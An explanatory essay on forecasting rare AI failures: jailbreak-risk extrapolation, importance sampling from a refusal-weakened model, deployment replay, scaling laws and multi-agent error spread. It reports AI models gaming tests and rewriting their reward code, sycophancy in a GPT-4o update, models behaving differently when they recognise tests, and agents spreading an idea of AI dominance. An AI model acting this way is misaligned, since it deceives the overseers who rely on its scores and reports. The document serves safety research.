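In a smaller and more realistic experiment, researchers sampled many replies to each prompt and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. In some cases, the worst prompt in the test set produced this information in less than 50 per cent of its replies, while the worst prompt in the larger set did so in more than 50 per cent. The forecasts predicted three-quarters of these cases.

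The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude. They could not check a forecast over that range, because doing so would require generating a billion prompts.

### Measuring a very small probability

The fixed sentence was a shortcut, since a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. Sampling replies avoids the shortcut but requires a great many replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much checking a single reply can miss. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training.

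| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single try used each model's most likely wording, and the 10,000 tries used random sampling.

To avoid drawing 10,000 replies every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity that leads it to refuse. They sample replies from the unsafe version and correct for its greater tendency to do harm:

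estimate = average of h × (probability under original)/(probability under unsafe version)

The probabilities are those of the exact reply, and h is 1 if a second model judges it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version half the time. In the ideal case, each harmful reply is then 5,000 times more likely under the unsafe version and gets a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimate is

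250 × (1/5,000)/500 = 1/10,000

Drawing 500 replies from the original would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harm at all.

The method works poorly if the unsafe version misbehaves in ways that the original rarely would. Most weights are then close to zero, and a few large ones determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' word choices, or by letting the unsafe version write only the start of a reply. They choose the blend and the strength of the change on a subset of the requests. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

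The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such contrasts, and 5 in a trillion is too rare to check by direct sampling. But direct sampling of more frequent harms confirmed that wording matters. With 100 tries per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 per cent of a subset of 100 original requests and to 61 per cent of their worst rewordings.

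These estimates could replace the fixed sentence in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy because a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. Any mistakes by the judging model carry over into the estimate.

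### Kinds of prompt that the test never included

The forecasts assume that the test and later use have the same mix of prompts, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines both assumptions. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, or if later use includes a dangerous kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test.

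In one constructed example, a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are ordinary attempts to get the password, but 0.32 per cent contain text that an algorithm has optimised to make the model fail. A test of 44 prompts usually includes none of these, while a later set of 891 usually includes at least one. If the test includes none, the line fitted to the top test scores describes only the ordinary attempts. It may fit them perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the forecast is reliable.

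Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

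Their remedy is to train the model until its worst behaviour follows the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst risk. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. The trained model did not do this in a check of longer replies.

Even a precise estimate of a rare behaviour's frequency applies only to the prompts used to produce it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. They generate artificial prompts and work towards the rare event in stages, keeping the most extreme cases each time. If each of three stages keeps a tenth, the final group represents 1 prompt in 1,000. For the same model, the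 estimate varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and they caution against reading their results as rates in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

A company with many users can test a new model on what people actually ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe doing this at OpenAI. They took recent conversations with an older model, removed that model's last reply and had the new model write another. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the new replies, which gave a forecast of how often each would occur after release. The researchers then ran the same graders on real traffic once the model was released. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

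The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers expected the model to use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but found that it did so in 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations, so that the prompts were exactly right and only the simulated environment could be wrong. Most of the largest errors remained. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked affected these forecasts fairly little.

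That result covers similar models released within months of one another. Williams and colleagues say it does not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, since people would then use them differently. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

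Replaying conversations has an advantage over ordinary tests because a model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of the real or replayed conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on that test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

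However, this method does not extrapolate to behaviours too rare to appear in the replayed conversations. OpenAI could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day across a billion daily messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has a 90 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. For failures that rare, developers need something like the extreme-value forecast or a deliberate search for prompts that cause them.

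### The GPT-4o update

A forecast also applies to only one version of a model. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. Each update involved new training that could change the elicitation probability of every prompt.

OpenAI began releasing one of these updates on 24 April 2025, finished the next day and started withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

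Before release, the standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account a week after the release, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers (Willison, 2025).

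Rarity does not explain this failure. OpenAI's staff could see within two days of the full release that the model was not behaving as intended, so the fault must have been fairly common. If it had affected even 1 reply in 20, a hundred test conversations would have had a 99 per cent chance of including an example. The trial users had probably met it already, but their approval counted in the update's favour. A trial a thousand times larger that still judged the update by users' approval would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. A small test designed to measure sycophancy could have caught the fault.

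Scale still affected how much harm the fault could do. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even if encouragement to act on impulse was dangerous for only a tiny share of them, that could be a large number of people. OpenAI also acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

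## AI abilities and faults that appear only in larger models

The forecasts in the previous section concern a finished model that answers more and more prompts. Developers also keep training larger models, which may do things that no earlier model did. A larger model's average error at predicting text is fairly easy to forecast from smaller models, but its abilities and faults are much harder to forecast. In 2026, even the trend in average error changed at one leading company.

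### A smooth curve for prediction error

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers measure the error. They take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms:

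loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gives three such tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means the predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Because the loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, researchers also call it log-perplexity.

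Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of training compute C:

loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls as a power law as training compute grows. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Later versions of the law include a minimum loss, because no model can predict text perfectly.

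A developer can use such a law to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But harm depends on what the model can do, and scores on particular tasks often follow much less regular curves than loss does.

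### The claim of sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022), defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. In one example, a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

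Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted wrong digits in the arithmetic answers, the scores improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models did slightly better than chance.

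The choice of scoring rule explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of how well small models predict large ones, choosing the rule carefully reduces irregular behaviour but does not eliminate it.

### Thirty steps without a mistake

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened in the others, and one mistake ruins the result. Then

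chance of completing the task = p^30

If p is 0.8, the model completes the task about 0.1 per cent of the time. This rises to 4 per cent when p is 0.9 and 74 per cent when it is 0.99. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step.

| Training compute | Each step succeeds | All 30 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.1% |
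| 100 | 90% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 47% |

A tester who gives each model 100 attempts will probably see no successes from the first two, about four from the third and 47 from the last. A tester who counted only completed tasks would report a sudden new ability, even though the models' skill at each step improved steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that such a jump need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters in practice, because the harm may depend on the whole task succeeding. If an attack on a computer network needs 30 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the attack about once in 800 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete it about three times in four. Repeated attempts can make even the weaker model dangerous, for the reasons given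 in the previous section, but a single user would notice a large difference between the two.

Programmers reported a similar effect in late 2025. Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as slightly better models that crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable.

The step-by-step score is useful only to someone who has measured it and knows how the steps combine. At 99 per cent a step, a 30-step task succeeds 74 per cent of the time, but a 100-step task succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Steps may also depend on one another. If a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right learns to find and repair half its mistakes, its success rate on the 30-step task rises from 4 to 21 per cent, even though its first attempts at each step are no better.

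### Seeing an ability early

Scoring each step is the simplest way to see progress before any whole task succeeds. Twenty problems of 30 steps provide 600 scored steps, enough to measure a success rate of 80 per cent to within about 3 percentage points. The estimate for the whole task is still rough. If steps succeed independently, a rate of 77 per cent per step gives a 0.04 per cent chance of completing all 30, and a rate of 83 per cent gives a chance nearly ten times as high.

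Testers can also let the model try each problem many times. At a success rate of 0.12 per cent, 10,000 attempts produce about 12 successes, so a tester can measure an ability that an ordinary test would score as zero. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The same report describes a task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

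Repeated attempts work only if the small model sometimes succeeds. The smallest model in the table would need about 4.5 million attempts to expect one success. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, can make the ability appear in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues found that the more examples they used, the smaller the model in which the ability first appeared. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to models without the extra training. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

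A forecast that reaches four times the compute covers 0.6 of an order of magnitude. It might give a developer useful warning about the next model, but very little about one trained with a thousand times the compute. OpenAI's coding forecast covered three orders of magnitude, but only for problems chosen because they suited the method.

### How often task scores follow a curve

Instead of starting from compute, an analyst can try to predict a task score from the loss. A common form of the curve is

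score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where the analyst fits a, b and c to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, the scores jumped, fell as the loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy to fit.

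Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three behaved differently between them. Scores on a test of common sense changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. A reading test seemed to show no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend was visible in the other study, which covered a wider range. The first section described this problem with short stretches of data.

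The text used to measure the loss can also change which training data looks better. On a test of answering questions in conversation, Lourie and colleagues found that one set looked better when they measured the loss on web pages, and another when they measured it on computer code. Given the 39 per cent figure, an analyst should check that a task follows a curve before extending the curve. The figure is not an estimate of how many dangerous abilities analysts could foresee, because the tasks were ordinary benchmarks and the models were small by current standards.

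Another encouraging result in *Small-Scale Experiments* is that models pretrained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. But developers rarely keep the data the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training settings by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 recipe needed about a forty-fourth of the compute that the 2019 recipe did. An ability that first appears in a very large model can therefore appear in much smaller ones a few years later, which weakens legal thresholds based on training compute.

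A more flexible method may predict ordinary scores better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. But a low average error is weak evidence that a method can predict jumps. A method that was exactly right on 65 tasks and missed a 50-percentage-point jump on the last would have an average error of only 0.8 points.

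### Reward gaming

After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that gets a high score without achieving what the developer wanted.

A small improvement in ability can make a fault appear abruptly. Suppose honest work on a task earns an average score of 0.7, while a trick earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training favours honest work when the trick works less than 70 per cent of the time. If a larger model raises that rate from 65 to 75 per cent, training starts to favour the trick.

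Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated such shifts in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained AI agents, systems that act over many steps, in four simulated settings with flawed scores. In one setting, agents steered cars joining a motorway and were scored on the average speed of traffic instead of the average journey time. Smaller models learned to merge. Models above a certain size held cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck. Average speed rose, but journey times, which the researchers wanted to keep short, got sharply worse. These were small networks in simulations, so the experiment shows that a threshold is possible but not where one would lie for a language model.

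Measurements on language models suggest that reinforcement learning contributes to faults such as cheating, sometimes more than size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on tasks where they could cheat, and compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, with a version given extensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 cheated on 0.6 per cent of tasks and the version with extensive reinforcement learning on 13.9 per cent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing. The survey warns against comparing such rates across unrelated models to judge the effect of size, because the models also differ in training, design and prompts.

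Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how a coding model learned to game its tests during training. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using incomplete tests with three deliberate loopholes. For example, a program could pass by returning a special object that counts as equal to any correct answer. They also ran a complete set of tests that were not used in training.

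The share passing the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent. The share passing the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while gaming rose to about 65 per cent of solutions. A developer who followed only the flawed tests would have thought the model kept improving. In one example, the model used the special object at step 40 as though it were a proper solution. By step 140, its written reasoning included "This is not solving the problem", but it still submitted the trick.

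Beigi and colleagues found an earlier warning sign. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed solution and asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and why. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting whether the solution would pass, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference. All three abilities improved before gaming became frequent, and high scores predicted later gaming even when almost none was visible. Training on the complete tests suppressed the gaming but did not remove this knowledge, and the gaming soon returned when the researchers brought back the flawed tests.

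The researchers also trained versions of the same model with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which isolates the effect of size better than comparing unrelated products. The larger models began to reason explicitly about the flawed tests and how to satisfy them. But the researchers had built in the loopholes themselves, and the early warning predicts only what happens later in the same training run, which is easier than predicting how a much larger model will behave.

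Other evidence points the opposite way. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents long programming tasks and measures the gap between their scores on visible tests and on hidden ones. Stronger models tend to have smaller gaps, although none has a gap of zero. This is good news about the quality of their work, but a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it cannot write a program that works in general, while a strong one may fail them because it exploited the visible tests. The gap can therefore shrink even if exploitation becomes more common.

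There is also evidence that learning to game tasks can lead models to more serious misbehaviour. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, without being trained to. They did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that models can behave this way but considers it uncertain whether they would after more natural training.

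### The trend that changed in 2026

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its training compute. To predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster must also predict how fast compute will grow and training methods will improve, just as Arrhenius's timetable depended on how fast coal burning grew.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the loss after pretraining of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a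 year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity increased from about 2 per cent to 14 per cent.

The chart plots loss against dates, so the scaling law may still have held. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute. If the law's exponent did not change, loss can fall seven times as fast only if compute grows by about seven times as many orders of magnitude a year. A company that used to triple its compute every year would have to multiply it by about 2,000 every year. More compute is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the company had been adding unusually little before.

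Much of the steep fall in OpenAI's loss may be catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, which made its loss fall abnormally slowly, and then applied two years of research and a reserve of computing power within a few months. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, fits this account fairly well. According to a report on the Swedish site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before. The report adds that OpenAI's acceleration could be four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

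Part of the break could also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If a passage has a total loss of 100, cutting it into 90 tokens instead of 100 raises the average loss per token from 1.00 to 1.11. At the old rate of progress, that would hide five years of improvement. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact, while the blog's author doubts it.

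### When loss and ability disagree

Techkoll reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a similar index from METR show no break in trend in early 2026. If loss measured everything important, progress on these indices should have sped up then too. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so improving that skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes.

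The reverse had happened in 2024, when developers began to train "reasoning" models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have about the same pretraining loss but ability scores of 127 and 149. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. An observer would have needed the ability indexes to detect the speed-up of 2024 and the loss to detect the change of 2026.

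The timing of a break also depends on the company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that the blogger still adds to, nostalgebraist finds that ability scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while scores for Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both breaks come from reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice, and the second break is weaker evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

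Whether AI progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration in one of the four measures it compares. That measure is built from machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits.

These disagreements complicate Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits for the loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's reply, notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which can teach models to game their rewards. There is also no list of which abilities appear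 at which loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart each ability would appear.

### How the forecasters did

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had made these forecasts on an expert panel in August 2025:

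| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by end of 2026 | passed 3 hours in April 2026, on track |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | possibly too high |

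The first two forecasts were higher than most people's, but models had exceeded both a year before their target date. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent until 2030.

He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged progress by percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as tiny when it was as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

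A test score cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100 per cent, but the odds of solving a problem can. If the odds double at regular intervals, the score goes from 2 to 4 per cent in one interval and from 33 to 50 per cent in a later one. The FrontierMath score went from 40 to 94 per cent in about nine months, so the odds rose from 0.67 to 15.7, or about four and a half doublings. Part of the apparent leap came from the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, as in the example of the 30-step task.

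Forecasts of AI's effects on society were more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Almost everyone was wrong about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7 per cent, partly because he expected a wider gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and its performance on problems that need a new idea.

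## Large numbers of AI agents acting on one another

A developer who tests one AI agent can measure how often it makes mistakes, but not whether other agents will correct those mistakes, ignore them or build on them. The test also doesn't show whether many agents will fail at once. Suppose an agent fails on 1 per cent of tasks and a company runs 1,000 copies of it. If the copies fail independently, about ten are failing at any moment while the rest keep working. If they all fail in the same situations, all 1,000 fail together 1 per cent of the time. The measured failure rate for one agent would be 1 per cent in both cases.

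A group of agents can make worse decisions than a single agent with the same information. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Each copy knew facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of trials, and groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent.

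Some groups are already far larger than four. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Yet Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds hardly any tests of groups in the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

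### Possible pairs and real contacts

A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, and ten times as many agents form about a hundred times as many pairs. A developer can limit the number of direct links by deciding which agents exchange messages. In Martin's team, one lead assigned work to 999 helpers, which made only 999 direct links. But the agents also shared a database and a code repository, so a note from any agent could reach any other. How many pairs of agents influenced each other depended on how much of this shared material each agent read.

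*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that adding links gives an error more chances to spread if every link carries the same amount of communication. If each sender instead has a fixed amount to divide among its recipients, and all agents are equally receptive, the reproduction number R stays the same however many links there are. The square law therefore requires each agent to communicate more as the population grows.

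### When one error causes others

Errors that spread between agents follow the chain formula in the first section. If each error causes R further errors on average, the expected total is 1/(1 − R). This is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99, and it has no limit when R reaches 1. An R of 0.9 is hard to distinguish from 0.99 by measurement, even though the expected total is ten times larger at 0.99. If the number of further errors varies like a count of independent random events, a tester would have to trace the consequences of about 470 errors to distinguish the two values with reasonable confidence.

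A large R can also go unnoticed in a small team, because at most six agents can be wrong in a team of six. Niu and colleagues ran six copies of the model grok-4.3 and planted a false claim in one of them. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability of between 74 and 90 per cent, and the false claim's stated reliability was 80 per cent. When the first agent had two, four or five neighbours, it caused an average of 0.667, 1.333 or 1.667 further errors, respectively, in the first round.

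The error did not spread to the whole team, even with an average above 1. The model always followed the source with the higher stated reliability, and only two of the six agents had a private source less than 80 per cent reliable, so the error stopped spreading once those two had accepted it. The experiment confirms that more links spread an error further when each link carries a full message. It does not measure how readily agents believe one another's mistakes in ordinary work.

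Unsupported claims decreased in a test closer to ordinary work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, in which each later agent revised the answers before it. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, about a fifth at each handover, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. This is evidence for an R below 1, but only in a chain, where each new answer passes to only one next agent. If two agents read each answer and each kept four-fifths of its errors, the number of copied errors would grow 1.6-fold at every step.

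Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found much stronger spread. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the first agent in teams built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on it, including in teams with a reviewer. Their model gives approximately

R = (chance of adoption per message × connectivity)/(rate of correction)

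If every agent in a team reads all the others, connectivity is the number of other agents. With ten agents, a 5 per cent chance of adoption and a 30 per cent chance of correction in each round, R is 0.05 × 9/0.3 = 1.5. Raising the chance of correction to 50 per cent lowers R to 0.9.

The result depended on where the error started and how it was worded. In one framework, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one in a worker reached 9.7 per cent of them. Placing the notice in an agent's instructions was also a harsh test, since developers train models to follow instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message, it corrupted the final result in at most 12 per cent of runs in all but one setting. When they presented it as company policy, it succeeded in at least 85 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks.

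### Ideas that agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on, using a team of six coding agents and a chain of up to ten brief meetings between pairs of agents. If an idea has a chance p of passing at each meeting, it tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others. For an idea that passes one time in ten, that means more than ten others.

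In the coding team, the idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair for groups of this size. In a large network, even a very small chance of infection per meeting (p) could matter. By the rule of three, a thousand meetings without an infection are compatible with a p as high as 0.3 per cent. In that worst case, an agent with 500 contacts would infect an average of 1.5 others (R = 1.5).

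Agents have also gathered in large numbers without anyone planning it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside investigation that counted roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their tasks. It is therefore unclear how far they persuaded one another and how far they had already gone wrong in the same way.

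### Conventions that no agent started with

A group can also develop a preference that its members did not have. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. Two agents, paired at random, each pick a name from a list. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games and isn't told that it belongs to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on one name by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

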